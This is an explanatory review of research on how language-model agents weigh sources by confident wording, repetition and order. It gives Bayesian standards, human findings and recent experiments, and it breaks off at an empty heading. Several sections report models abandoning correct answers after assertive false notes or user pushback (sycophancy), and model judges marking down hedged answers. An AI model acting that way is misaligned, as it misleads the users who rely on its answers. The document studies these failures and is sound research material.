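# How language-model agents weigh sources by assertiveness, repetition and order of encounter

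## What does it mean for a model to weigh sources well?

A language model is a computer program that is trained on a very large body of writing to continue text and can answer questions. Many of these programs now also search the web, open several pages and write a report on what the pages establish. The pages often disagree, some repeat one another, and few indicate how reliable they are. The report will reflect some weighting of those pages, good or bad.

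Three features of a source might affect how much weight a model gives it, though none has a necessary connection with truth. The first is assertiveness, meaning how certain the wording sounds while the claim itself stays the same ("the bridge may be unsafe" against "the bridge is unsafe"). The second is how often the claim appears, and the third is when in the sequence the model encounters it. Researchers call such features cues, a term that covers anything about a source or its presentation that may change how much a model relies on it. To judge whether a model handles these cues badly, we first need an account of handling them well, which is mostly elementary probability.

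### How a source gets into a model

A model works one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with OpenAI's GPT-3. After the words "John took his hat and", GPT-3 gave "left" 31%, "went" 19%, "coat" 13% and "put" 12%. The program running the model picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. A setting called temperature controls how it picks. At zero it always takes the most probable token, and at one it draws at random according to the probabilities.

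A model's context is the text in front of it when it answers. The version of GPT-3 that Griffin and colleagues used accepted prompts of up to 4,000 tokens; current models accept far more. Ordinarily, nothing carries over from one prompt to the next. Griffin and colleagues wanted to show GPT-3 a statement and ask about it later, but they couldn't use two separate prompts because the second would contain no trace of the first. A model can therefore use information from a source only if that information is in the context or the model learned it in training.

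Source text usually enters a model's context in one of two ways. In retrieval, software searches a collection for documents that match the question and pastes them in beside it, so the model receives them all at once. The other way is through an agent, which is a language model that acts through tools over several steps. The agent runs searches and opens pages, adding each result to its context, until it writes an answer. It therefore receives its sources one after another, and an early page can affect which pages it opens later.

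Training gives a model prior knowledge, meaning the answers it would produce before reading any source. These answers can be badly wrong. In the study by Griffin and colleagues, GPT-3 and human participants rated the statement that spiders have exactly six legs, on a scale where 6 means "definitely true". GPT-3's average rating was 6.0, and the human average was 2.0. If a retrieval system had supplied that model with an encyclopedia page on spiders, the page would have correctly contradicted its prior knowledge. But if the retrieved page is a hoax about a subject covered well in training, the prior knowledge is right and the page is wrong. A rule of always relying on the document, or always relying on prior knowledge, therefore fails in one of these cases.

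### Two readings of what a model "believes"

Experimenters can measure how sources affect a model's answers without deciding whether the model has beliefs. They can record the probability the model assigns to each candidate answer, such as "true" or "false", before it writes one, or they can let it write an answer and record that.

The two measurements can disagree badly. If a page raises the probability of "true" from 55% to 85%, the model at temperature zero writes "true" before and after, and an experimenter who counts only written answers finds no effect. If another page raises the probability from 49% to 51%, the written answer flips, and the same experimenter records a complete reversal from a two-point shift. Probabilities register smaller changes, but users see and act on the written answer, so neither measurement can replace the other.

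A model can also write a number, as in "I am 80% sure" or a rating from 1 to 6 like those Griffin and colleagues collected. This number is part of the written output and need not match the probability that the model assigned to the answer. Many models write out reasoning before answering, so the probability of the final answer depends on what that reasoning contains. Where a company does not release its model's probabilities, experimenters can run the same prompt many times and count how often each answer appears.

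### The standard

The standard uses odds: the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Even odds are 1, or 50%. Call any text that states the claim a report, whether or not its author gathered the information. Each report has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the report would say this if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would say this if the claim were false. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

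odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

If a source is right 65% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, one report from it supporting the claim has a likelihood ratio of 0.65 / 0.35, or about 1.86. That report raises the probability of the claim from 50% to 65%. A second report is an independent confirmation if it comes from an equally reliable source that made its own observation, with errors unconnected to those of the first. It multiplies the odds by 1.86 again, to about 3.45, or a probability of 77.5%. A third independent confirmation raises the odds to about 6.4, or 86.5%.

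Now suppose that the second and third authors copied the first. A copy adds no observation, because its author would have printed the same sentence whether the claim was true or false. Given the first report, each copy therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 65%. A reader who still arrives at 86.5% is double counting, which means treating several reports from one origin as separate evidence. With ten reports from one origin, the same mistake produces 99.8%.

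Prior knowledge sets the starting odds. If a model has good reason to give a claim only a 20% chance before reading anything, three independent reports should raise that to about 62%, while three copies of one report should raise it to only about 32%. A model that doesn't notice the copying would therefore judge the claim more likely true than false, when it should judge the opposite.

Allahverdyan and Galstyan (2014), in *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, accept Bayes' rule as the normative standard for revising opinions but find it inadequate for describing persuasion. They object that a listener who applies the rule each time an adviser repeats an opinion ends up certain, and that the rule moves even a listener who already agreed exactly with the adviser. These may be fair objections to the rule as a description of people, but they do little to weaken it as a standard. The listener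 becomes certain only if every repetition is counted as new evidence, which is the double counting just described. And a listener who already agrees with the adviser should still move if the adviser has separate grounds for the opinion. For example, if two independent observers each reach 65% from even odds, their combined evidence should put them at 77.5%.

Allahverdyan and Galstyan's other worry, which is harder to dismiss, is that the rule requires the probability of each report in each state of the world, and it may be too much to assume that such numbers exist and are available. For an ordinary web page they usually aren't. Experimenters can avoid this problem by inventing the sources and stating how reliable they are and how they depend on one another. The rule then gives one correct probability, the exact posterior, to compare with the model's answer, though reports that only partly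 depend on one another take more arithmetic. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines bias in a language model as a systematic and reproducible deviation from a computable correct answer.

When no exact posterior is available, a matched pair can still show whether a feature affects the model's answer. The two prompts in a pair are identical except for that feature, so if the answers differ, the feature caused the difference. Whether the model was right to change its answer depends on the feature.

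### Confident wording

A speaker's assertiveness is evidence only to the extent that the speaker's confidence tracks their accuracy. A careful writer might use "is" for claims that turn out true 90% of the time and "may be" for claims that turn out true 60% of the time. A reader who starts at even odds should then move to 90% on this writer's flat assertions and to 60% on the hedged ones, so the wording alone changes the likelihood ratio from 1.5 to 9. A second writer chooses between "is" and "may be" for rhythm and is right 65% of the time in either case, so a reader should give the same credence to both wordings.

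Over-trust here means relying on a source more than the calculation supports, but a model can also rely on a source too little. A model that ignored wording altogether would do fine with the second writer. If the first writer hedges half the time, however, the model would assign 75% to all of that writer's claims, which is too low for the flat assertions and too high for the hedged ones.

Psychologists studied how people weigh sources long before there were models to test. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) showed college students two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser's confidence roughly matched his results, and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Price and Stone explained this by a confidence heuristic, the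 assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

It can be reasonable to assume that confident people are accurate. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out in *Cheap talk and credibility* that confidence often did go with accuracy in earlier studies, so people who followed it may have been rational, although other research found the connection weak or absent. They therefore varied confidence and accuracy independently. Participants estimated people's weights from photographs with the help of an adviser who was either very confident (95% on average) or not (30%), and either right or wrong. When participants learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs, they gave low credibility ratings to the confident adviser who was repeatedly wrong. In a second study, where feedback was missing or cost something, confident advisers were influential whether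 or not they were accurate. The more confident the adviser, the less interested participants were in buying his performance record. This is worrying because it suggests that confidence can discourage people from checking whether it is deserved.

Not everyone follows the heuristic. Palmeira and Heath (2025) report in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones.

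### Repeated claims

The standard for repetition follows from the 65% example. Further reports count to the extent that they are independent, and a reader can judge that only from their provenance, meaning where the information came from and who passed it on. Ten outlets that each sent a reporter provide much stronger evidence than ten that ran the same agency story. A newspaper that telephones the original witness before reprinting the story provides more than a copy but less than a separate observer, because the call adds a little new evidence. Too much suspicion also reduces accuracy. A model that assumed all agreement was copying would stay at 65% when three separate observers justify 86.5%.

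Repetition seems to make people more confident that a statement is true, even when nobody presents the repetition as evidence. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had subjects rate, on three occasions two weeks apart, how sure they were that each of 60 plausible but obscure statements was true. Some statements were repeated on every occasion. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether they were true or false, while ratings of the statements that appeared only once did not change. Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect.

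Rom and Unkelbach (2017), in *A Referential Theory of the Truth Effect*, argue that the processes that make repeated statements seem truer should lead to valid beliefs. If true statements circulate more than false ones, having met a statement before is weak evidence for it. But the argument doesn't apply when someone controls how often a statement appears, as an experimenter does, or a person who posts the same claim on twenty websites.

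Correlation neglect is a different failing, in which people have several sources but do not discount for what the sources share. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found experimentally that many people overlook double-counting, so their beliefs move too far when a story is repeated. Their leading example is the news media. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, similarly found across four experiments that participants were as confident in a conclusion backed by a false consensus as in one backed by independent primary sources.

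Some of this may happen because participants don't understand what makes sources independent. Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"* describes later experiments, one using fictional Twitter posts about an election abroad, that made clear when sources had used different data and methods. The illusion shrank, and people found true consensus more convincing than false consensus. A test that doesn't make clear where sources got their information therefore can't distinguish a reader who ignores dependence between them from one who couldn't detect it.

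### Order

The order in which a reader meets a fixed set of reports should not matter, because combining them means multiplying odds, and multiplication gives the same product in any order. Take two independent 65% reports in favour of a claim and one 80% report against it. With the contrary report last, the probability runs from 50% to 65%, then 77.5%, then 46%. With the contrary report first, it runs from 50% to 20%, then 32%, then the same 46%. Psychologists call it primacy when the final answer leans towards whatever came first, and recency when it leans towards whatever came last.

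Position is sometimes informative, however. If Monday's page lists a road as closed and Thursday's lists it as open, a reader should trust the later page, because the road may have reopened. A correction that withdraws an earlier report also removes most of that report's value as evidence. In both cases, the reader should rely on the date or the retraction and reach the same conclusion even if they open the newer page first. Rank in search results is a less clear case. It is evidence of reliability if the search engine puts more reliable pages on top, but a reader would need some reason to think it does.

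Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn gave the best-known account of order effects in people in 1992. In their belief-adjustment model, a person holds a current opinion and adjusts it as each item comes in. Qiao and Lagnado (2025) summarise the model's predictions in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*. For short and simple material, people who give one judgment at the end should show primacy, and people who judge after every item should show recency. For complex material, the model predicts recency either way, on the grounds that holding everything in mind is hard and the latest items are the easiest to recall. It predicts no order effect when the evidence all points the same way, as *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) sets out.

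Qiao and Lagnado tested order effects using a criminal case with four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Participants who judged after every item put the final probability of guilt at 67% when the prosecution evidence came last and at 48% when the defence evidence did. Participants who judged only after each set of four showed no reliable difference, although one had been predicted for complex material. Order also made no reliable difference in a follow-up where people judged the first set item by item and the second as a whole.

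The participants who judged item by item stayed fairly close to Bayes' rule, as calculated from their own previous belief and their own estimate of how strong each new item was. The rule itself cannot produce an order effect, so the effect probably came from those estimates, with the same item seeming stronger or weaker depending on what preceded it. Small departures from the rule at each step could also have added up.

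In a working paper, however, Sarnoff finds that beliefs are close to the statistical benchmark on average, and that only a quarter to a third of participants show any dependence on order. Those participants overreact to the latest signal when it conflicts with their earlier beliefs. The delay before answering also seems to matter. Reviewing earlier experiments, Allahverdyan and Galstyan report that studies generally find recency when people answer soon after the last item, and that this changes to primacy when they answer much later.

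### People and models

These human findings suggest hypotheses about models, but a model may show the same effect for a different reason. Griffin and colleagues ran an illusory truth experiment on 1,000 people and on 1,000 simulated participants generated by GPT-3. Earlier exposure raised truth ratings by about 0.26 points on a six-point scale in people and by 0.54 in GPT-3. In both groups the effect disappeared when the earlier task had also been to rate truth. The usual explanation in people is fluency, meaning that a statement they have met before is easier to process and they take the ease as a sign of truth. GPT-3 had no earlier encounter to draw on, so the experimenters put a recap of its previous ratings in the prompt, and the model had both the statement and its own rating available as it answered. The results are consistent with something like fluency inside the network, but also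 with the model reproducing a pattern in how people write about statements they have already discussed.

Huang and colleagues argue that behaviour alone cannot show whether a bias comes from a stable feature of a model's internal computation or from sensitivity to the surface of the prompt. A model that matches people on one finding also may not match them on the next. In their second study, Griffin and colleagues repeated a 15-country experiment on slanted news articles with GPT-3 as the reader. GPT-3 reproduced the finding that blaming immigrants made an article less persuasive, which had surprised the original researchers. In the original experiment, some of the slanted articles also had a stronger effect on willingness to act among people who felt economically and socially hard done by, but GPT-3 did not show this relationship.

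## Do models give more weight to claims stated confidently?

Language models sometimes drop a correct answer after reading a note that names a wrong one, and they do so more often when the note sounds certain. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, measured this with Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Ni took questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and cut the options to four. Ni first put each question to the model seven times, varying the format and the order of the options, and kept 300 that it always answered correctly.

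Ni then added an assertive or hedged note to the prompt. The assertive note read "The answer is B", and the hedged one read "I think the answer is probably B, but I am not sure." Both always named the wrong option that the model had been most likely to choose in the earlier rounds. Ni attributed the note to the session organiser, a named professor of the subject or another participant, and placed it at the end of the system message (the standing instructions that precede the user's text), just before the question, or just after the options. Some notes also included a false argument for the wrong option, written by another model to be as persuasive as possible. Ni tested every combination, so the assertive and hedged notes form matched pairs.

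Without a note, the model got 0.9% of these questions wrong. Compared with hedged wording, assertive wording added 16 percentage points of error when the note stood alone and 27 points when the false argument followed. Nearly all the wrong answers were the one that the note had named. The error rates (in percent) for two of the speakers show how much the effect varied:

| Speaker and wording | Note alone, before question | Note alone, after options | With argument, before question | With argument, after options |
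|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser, assertive | 29.3 | 49.9 | 90.0 | 81.9 |
| Organiser, hedged | 9.3 | 12.2 | 64.5 | 32.0 |
| Participant, assertive | 12.5 | 17.8 | 66.1 | 26.8 |
| Participant, hedged | 6.1 | 6.6 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The mildest note, a hedged one from another participant placed after the options, raised the error rate only to 6.6%. An assertive note from the organiser in the same place raised it to 49.9%, partly because the speaker changed. When both notes came from the organiser, the error rate was 12.2% with hedged wording and 49.9% with assertive wording, a difference of 38 points, compared with 11 points when both came from the participant. The model seems to have given confident wording more weight when it came from someone who might be expected to know.

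This result comes from one model, which may be unusually deferential. Ni cites work by Kumar and Chopra in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers but fewer than 1% of those from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ni repeated the comparison with a second, independently written set of prompts, using notes without arguments. Assertive wording again raised error, but by less. Many outputs in this version ended without an answer, including 60 to 80 of every 300 that followed an assertive note from the organiser. The effect ranges from 1.5 to 23.7 points depending on how those outputs are counted. The direction therefore held under both sets of prompts, but the second gives little information about the size.

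### Where the note stands

The experiment's main result was that the effect of a note's placement depended on whether the note included a false argument. Notes without the argument produced 21.7% error after the options and 10.9% in the system message, averaged over the organiser and the participant and over both wordings. Adding the argument reversed the pattern, with 67.2% error when the note came before the question and 40.4% when it came after the options. Ni found the same reversal with a third set of prompts, which used only assertive notes.

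Moving the note from the system message to the top of the user's message, still before the question, raised error by only 3.4 points when the note gave no argument and 5.6 points when it gave one. Many earlier comparisons of "system" and "user" notes also moved the text from before the question to after it, so they were probably measuring mostly the effect of position.

The experiment doesn't show why arguments and bare notes have such different effects. Length alone is a poor explanation, because adding a paragraph of unrelated everyday sentences after the bare note lowered error by 4 to 7 points wherever the note appeared.

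Estimating the effect of assertiveness from a single placement can mislead. With the organiser's bare note, assertive wording added 13 points of error in the system message and 38 points, about three times as much, after the options.

### When the user makes the claim

Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026), in *AfriSyCo*, studied confident wording in conversation. They gave seven open-weight models multiple-choice questions in Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Swahili, Twi and Yoruba. When a model answered correctly, they sent a follow-up message in English that named a wrong option. In one version, they labelled this option either "Candidate answer:" or "Correct answer:". In half of the messages, they also told the model to check the question independently.

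Across 1,415 cases in which a model's first answer was correct, assertive framing raised selection of the wrong option by 30.4 percentage points (95% CI 28.4 to 32.3). Telling the model to verify the claim helped less when the framing was assertive. The instruction cut selection of the wrong option from 74.7% to 67.0% with assertive framing, and from 54.1% to 26.8% without it.

The narrow interval around the 30.4-point figure understates the uncertainty, because it accounts only for the choice of questions. The three phrasings of the follow-up had effects of 20.1, 28.5 and 42.5 points, and accounting for the choice of phrasing as well widened the interval to between 20.7 and 42.0. The effect also ranged from 9.2 points in one model to 47.0 in another. In a separate test with follow-ups written in Twi, a paraphrase cut one model's selection of the wrong option from 70.8% to 4.2%.

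The messages being compared also differ in more than confidence. Another phrasing contrasted "A possible answer is" with "The correct answer is". Every option in a multiple-choice test is a possible answer, so the weaker message doesn't claim that the option is correct. The third phrasing told the model to "treat" the option as correct, so a model that did so may simply have been following an instruction. By contrast, Ni's hedged note makes the same claim as the assertive one, but with "probably". Part of the 30.4 points may therefore reflect whether the messages in these phrasings made a claim at all.

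A user's endorsement also differs from a statement in a document. A model that changes its answer after reading a web page has presumably treated the page as evidence, but one that changes its answer after a user's message may just be agreeing with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. A model could be highly sycophantic and still read documents sensibly, or the reverse, so the conversational result is weak evidence about how an agent would treat a confident page. Ni's notes fall somewhere in between, because they come from a third party but are short messages placed in the prompt for the model to act on.

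*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) compared framings of a user's opinion across 14 models. Confidence was among the three most influential, but it had less influence when the opinion was wrong. This suggests that a model's existing knowledge limits how much a user's confidence can sway its answers.

### Changing the tone without changing the claim

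It is hard to make a passage sound more certain without changing anything else. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, did this by substituting words and phrases to produce three versions of written explanations of moral judgments about pictures. The hedged version used words such as "might", "perhaps" and "seems", the neutral version used words such as "likely" and "suggests", and the confident version used "definitely", "clear" and "it is evident that". The researchers counted these markers and compared the versions' lengths, which differed by 1.5 tokens on average, so readers were not simply responding to length.

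In the tone experiment, each of 800 human participants saw one explanation and reported whether its reasoning contained an error. They reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Tone hardly changed their agreement with the judgment or their trust in the system. Confident wording apparently made people look less closely without making them more convinced. Park and colleagues also had six models look for errors in the same set of explanations, but they did not report whether tone affected the models, so their study offers only a method for testing this.

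Changing how confidently a sentence is worded can also change its meaning, even when the rewording is careful. Unlike "the man is stealing", "it is evident that the man is stealing" also includes a claim about the evidence. Changing "may be" to "is" removes doubt, while changing "is" to "definitely is" adds emphasis, and models may not respond to both changes in the same way.

### Hedged answers before model judges

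Developers often use one language model to grade the answers of another. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests how such judges treat hedges and emphasis. Five models received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to mark the candidate answer right or wrong. The experimenters inserted phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "I am confident that" into the candidate answers, and human annotators checked that the results read naturally.

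When OpenAI's GPT-4o judged correct answers written by GPT-4, it accepted 92.7% of the plain ones, 91.2% of the emphatic ones and 73.7% of the hedged ones. Meta's much smaller Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of the plain answers and 47.8% of the hedged ones. Most of the model judges accepted plain answers most often and hedged ones least often, though GPT-4-turbo was slightly more likely to accept these correct answers when they were hedged. Human judges were about 87% accurate regardless of wording.

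These hedges should have made no difference, because the judge had the reference answer and didn't need to treat a writer's doubt as a clue to whether an answer was right. This makes the experiment stronger evidence of a mistake than most of the others, although its models are now at least two years old and the larger ones generally did better.

With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5 in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the experimenters added hedges to GPT-4o's answers. A developer who chose models this way would be selecting against those that hedge their answers.

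Models show a related bias when they score job interviews. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), they gave confident answers an average score of 3.276 and hedged answers 2.610, and every model tested scored hedged answers lower. This is harder to call an outright mistake, because an interviewer has no answer key and a candidate's hedging could equally reflect a real gap in knowledge or good manners.

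### An older result that seems to disagree

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) found in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* that confident writing did little to make a web page more convincing to models. They collected contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web passages arguing each side. A model read one passage for "yes" and one for "no", then answered using only those two texts. A passage's win rate was the share of these pairings in which the model sided with it.

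Wan and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Instant rewrite the "yes" passages in various ways and compared the effect of each change with that of adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Making a passage sound extremely confident or adding scientific references had a neutral to negative effect. Adding a line at the top to say that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. They concluded that models relied heavily on relevance and largely ignored style.

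This result may differ from Ni's because the two experiments made different comparisons. Ni compared a hedged claim with a flat one. Wan and colleagues compared ordinary web prose, much of it presumably already assertive, with prose that a model had been told to make extremely confident. The model judges in the previous experiment also tended to penalise hedges heavily and emphasis slightly. Both results would make sense if removing hedges helps a claim but adding emphasis to a flat statement doesn't.

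The rewriting may have changed more than the tone. Claude Instant was told to keep the content but make every sentence clear and unambiguous, which would be hard if a passage's argument depended on its qualifications. The rewritten passages also shared slightly less wording with the question. Their longest run of words in common with it averaged 2.17 words, compared with 2.41 for passages that had only a made-up author's name and phone number added. If models give more weight to relevant passages, even a small loss of relevance could offset some benefit from confidence.

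The tasks also differed. Wan and colleagues paired passages averaging 365 words with passages taking the opposite view, so the model had plenty to consider besides tone, whereas Ni's note gave no reasons. Wan and colleagues also used models of the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation, and newer models might respond differently even to the same passages. Their result is good evidence that making ordinary prose more emphatic did little to make it more persuasive to those models, but poor evidence about the effect of hedged wording.

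### Confident peers

Developers increasingly run several agents together, so one agent's confident mistake could spread to the rest. The notes from "another participant" in Ni's experiment come closest to testing this. When such a note stood alone after the options, assertive wording raised the error rate from 6.6% to 17.8%. When the note came before the question with a false argument, assertive wording raised the rate from 48.0% to 66.1%. But a labelled note is only a rough substitute for a discussion, in which agents can question one another and a confident agent may have to back down.

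Seo and colleagues give some reason to expect a weaker effect between AIs. When they attributed an opinion to different outside sources, attributing it to another AI added the least influence. Their reported comparisons don't appear to test how confident that AI sounded, so a confident AI might still have more influence than a hesitant one.

An agent's earlier reasoning may also protect it from accepting a wrong claim. In a second experiment, Ni used 100 questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time, and looked at the cases where its first answer was right. When the prompt included "Another participant says the answer is", followed by a wrong letter, the model erred in 27.6% of these cases. The error rate fell to 1.9% when the model's earlier reasoning and answer were in the context. It was 1.0% when the prompt attributed the same reasoning to another participant, so the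 model didn't need to think the reasoning was its own.

The model was also less likely to correct a wrong first answer when it could see its earlier reasoning. A note giving only the right answer corrected it 80.2% of the time without that reasoning in view and 23.3% with it. Showing an agent its own earlier work may therefore make it less likely to be misled by a confident peer, but also less likely to accept a correction from a peer who is right.

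### When is it a mistake?

A model can be right to give more weight to confident claims if the speaker's confidence tracks accuracy, but in most of these experiments the model had to guess whether it did. The size of Ni's wording effect is not obviously unreasonable. The odds of error, calculated from average error rates, were about 3.7 times higher with assertive wording when the note stood alone, and about 3.2 times higher when it came with an argument. For the careful writer described earlier, the wording would justify a factor of six. The comparison is rough, because rates of written answers are not the model's probabilities, but it shows that a large response to wording can be correct.

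The overall amount of error is harder to defend. Without a note, the model answered 99.1% of the questions correctly, or odds of about 110 to 1. If the note's author is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options when mistaken, the author would need to be right about 97% of the time for the note to make the wrong option as likely as the model's original answer. The model had some excuse for following a note from a session organiser, who might have the answer key. But a flat statement from another participant, who has no such advantage, raised error from 0.9% to 17.8%, even though the system message had told the model to think for itself.

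Even this calculation makes the model look a little worse than it should. Ni chose questions that the model reliably got right, so nearly every change of answer was bound to be a mistake. The model had no information about this selection. Deferring to confident claims could reduce accuracy on these questions but improve it on questions the model often gets wrong.

Awuni and colleagues followed up on 2,626 wrong first answers by naming either the correct option or another wrong one. They compared endorsing that option with only mentioning it and asking the model to check. Endorsement had about the same effect whether the option was correct or wrong, with a difference of 1.1 points and an interval that included zero. The models had already failed these questions, so they probably knew too little to tell a good correction from a bad one. This may explain why the result differs from Seo and colleagues'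 finding that confidence counts for less behind a wrong opinion. For such questions, whether deferring to a confident speaker helps depends almost entirely on how often the speaker is right.

Another approach is to use people as the standard. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) added markers, such as appeals to authority, to otherwise identical answers and tested whether competent human raters would mark them down as the model judges had. The judges' scores fell by 0.57 to 1.56 points across four kinds of marker, while the human ratings stayed equivalent, so the experimenters concluded that the judges were overreacting. None of the markers were hedges, but the same test would work for hedges. But people are not always a good standard. Confident wording made readers in Park and colleagues' study less likely to report errors, and a model that responded the same way would pass a test based on human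 ratings. A firmer test would tell the model how often a source is right when it sounds certain and how often when it hedges, then compare the model's answer with the exact posterior.

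## Do models use what they are told about a source's reliability?

A reader who knows how often each source is right has little need to judge by tone. Suppose two sources disagree about a yes-or-no question. One is right 90% of the time but hedges, and the other is right 60% of the time but sounds certain. Starting from even odds, the first source's record multiplies the odds that its answer is correct by 9, and the second's divides them by 1.5, which leaves the hedging source ahead by 6 to 1. If tone adds no further information, a model that uses the records will side with the hedging source. Wording, repetition and order can do the most harm when a model neglects the records, because it then has little else to go on.

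Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested whether models use records of a source's past accuracy. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios. In one, a reference binder is in either the upper or the lower cabinet, and a trusted record gives its location at 10:00. Two sources later make conflicting reports, and the model must say which location the evidence better supports for 14:00. The scenario also lists eight earlier reports from each source and whether a later check confirmed each one. One source was right seven times and the other four.

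Each scenario came in two versions that differed only in which source had the better record. If a model uses the records, its choice should tend to change between the versions. In a separate request, Zhang and colleagues asked the model which source had been right more often.

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, but exchanging the sources' records moved its choices by 0 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol identified the better source every time and always sided with it, so the exchange moved its choices by 100 points. The table covers the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios and omits the two smallest of the 13 models, which mostly failed to give usable answers. The last four columns show how many percentage points each change moved a model's choices.

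| Model | Identified better source (%) | Exchanging records | Independence | Event time | Text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 48.8 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 27.3 | 14.0 |
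| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 69.5 | −28.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 75.8 | 0.4 | 22.7 | 17.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.2 | 0.3 | 13.7 | 32.2 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |

A score of 0 does not necessarily mean the model made a mistake. With two possible answers, a source that is right four times in eight does no better than chance, so its report has a likelihood ratio of 1. The other source's report has a ratio of 7, or about 4 after allowing for its short record. That favours the better source, but other evidence could outweigh it, and the trusted record from 10:00 might still hold. In this part of the experiment, both reports also lacked part of the item's identifier, so they might have concerned a different item. Zhang and colleagues therefore set no correct answer. The results do show that a model's ability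 to identify the better source is a very poor predictor of whether it will act on that knowledge.

The models also ran under different settings, which weakens the comparison between them. The Qwen models ran without written reasoning and always gave their most probable answer, which can hide smaller effects of the records. The commercial models ran at their providers' settings. The difference in settings could explain part of the gap between Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol, although GPT-5.4 also ran at its provider's settings and moved only 6.3 points.

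A model can also identify the better source without knowing each source's record accurately. Qwen3.8-27B could rank two unequal records, but when the records were equal it almost never recognised the tie (0.3% of the time when both sources had been right seven times, and 3.0% when both had been right four times). In a related test, it gave both sources' exact scores correctly in only 36.2% of cases.

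### What the choices depended on

Zhang and colleagues changed three other features of the scenarios. They varied independence by having the reports either trace back to one original record or come from separate ones. They varied event time by having a report describe events at either 08:00, before the trusted 10:00 record, or 12:00, after it. A careful reader would give an 08:00 report much less weight, because it is out of date by 10:00. They varied text order by changing only the arrangement of the paragraphs. In the text-order column, a negative figure means the model leaned towards what it read last, and a positive one means it leaned towards what it read first.

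GPT-5.4 largely ignored the sources' records, but independence moved its choices by 70.2 points, so a model can neglect one kind of information about sources and still use another. Records moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 100 points and independence by 0.7, but independence had little room to change them in that part of the experiment because the sources' reliability had already settled nearly all of them. In another test, two messengers passed on either the same record or two separate ones. The separate records moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points, GPT-5.4's by 75.0 and Qwen3.8-27B's by 20.0.

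Qwen3.5-27B comes closest to the danger described at the start of this section. It had the sources' records and could identify the better source when asked, but swapping those records shifted its choices by less than 1 point. Reordering the paragraphs, which gave no information about reliability, shifted them by almost 44 points.

An ordinary accuracy test would not detect this. When Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record of the situation at 14:00, every model in the table answered at least 96% of the questions correctly.

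### Restating the facts and adding a rule

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make three of the Qwen models use the records, this time with all 500 scenarios. They tested four versions of extra text, inserted just before the final question. The first was filler, the second restated the facts about each source in prose, and the third gave the same facts as a structured list. The fourth added to the list a general rule to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the time of the events, and not to decide by order alone.

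Restating the facts in prose raised the effect of exchanging the records from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 points in Qwen3.6-27B. Restating them as a list gave effects of 25.2 and 17.8 points, and adding the rule to the list raised these to 64.4 and 65.0. None of these changes added new evidence, so both models could use the records all along but mostly did not. Because the rule always came with the list, the experiment can't show what the rule would do alone.

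The filler reduced the effect of text order in Qwen3.5-27B from 41.8 to 16.0 points, perhaps because the last report no longer came right before the question. Restating the facts reduced it further, to 6.6 points.

These remedies did not work on every model. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect of exchanging the records never rose above 0.6 points, although the rule made the model more sensitive to whether reports came from separate records. Zhang and colleagues did not include Qwen3.8-27B in this experiment. In a similar earlier test with 300 scenarios, adding the sources' exact scores to the prompt raised the effect to 21.7 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 23.0 in Qwen3.6-27B, but left it at zero in Qwen3.8-27B. A developer who adds such a rule would need to test whether it works on their model.

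### When the prompt states a percentage

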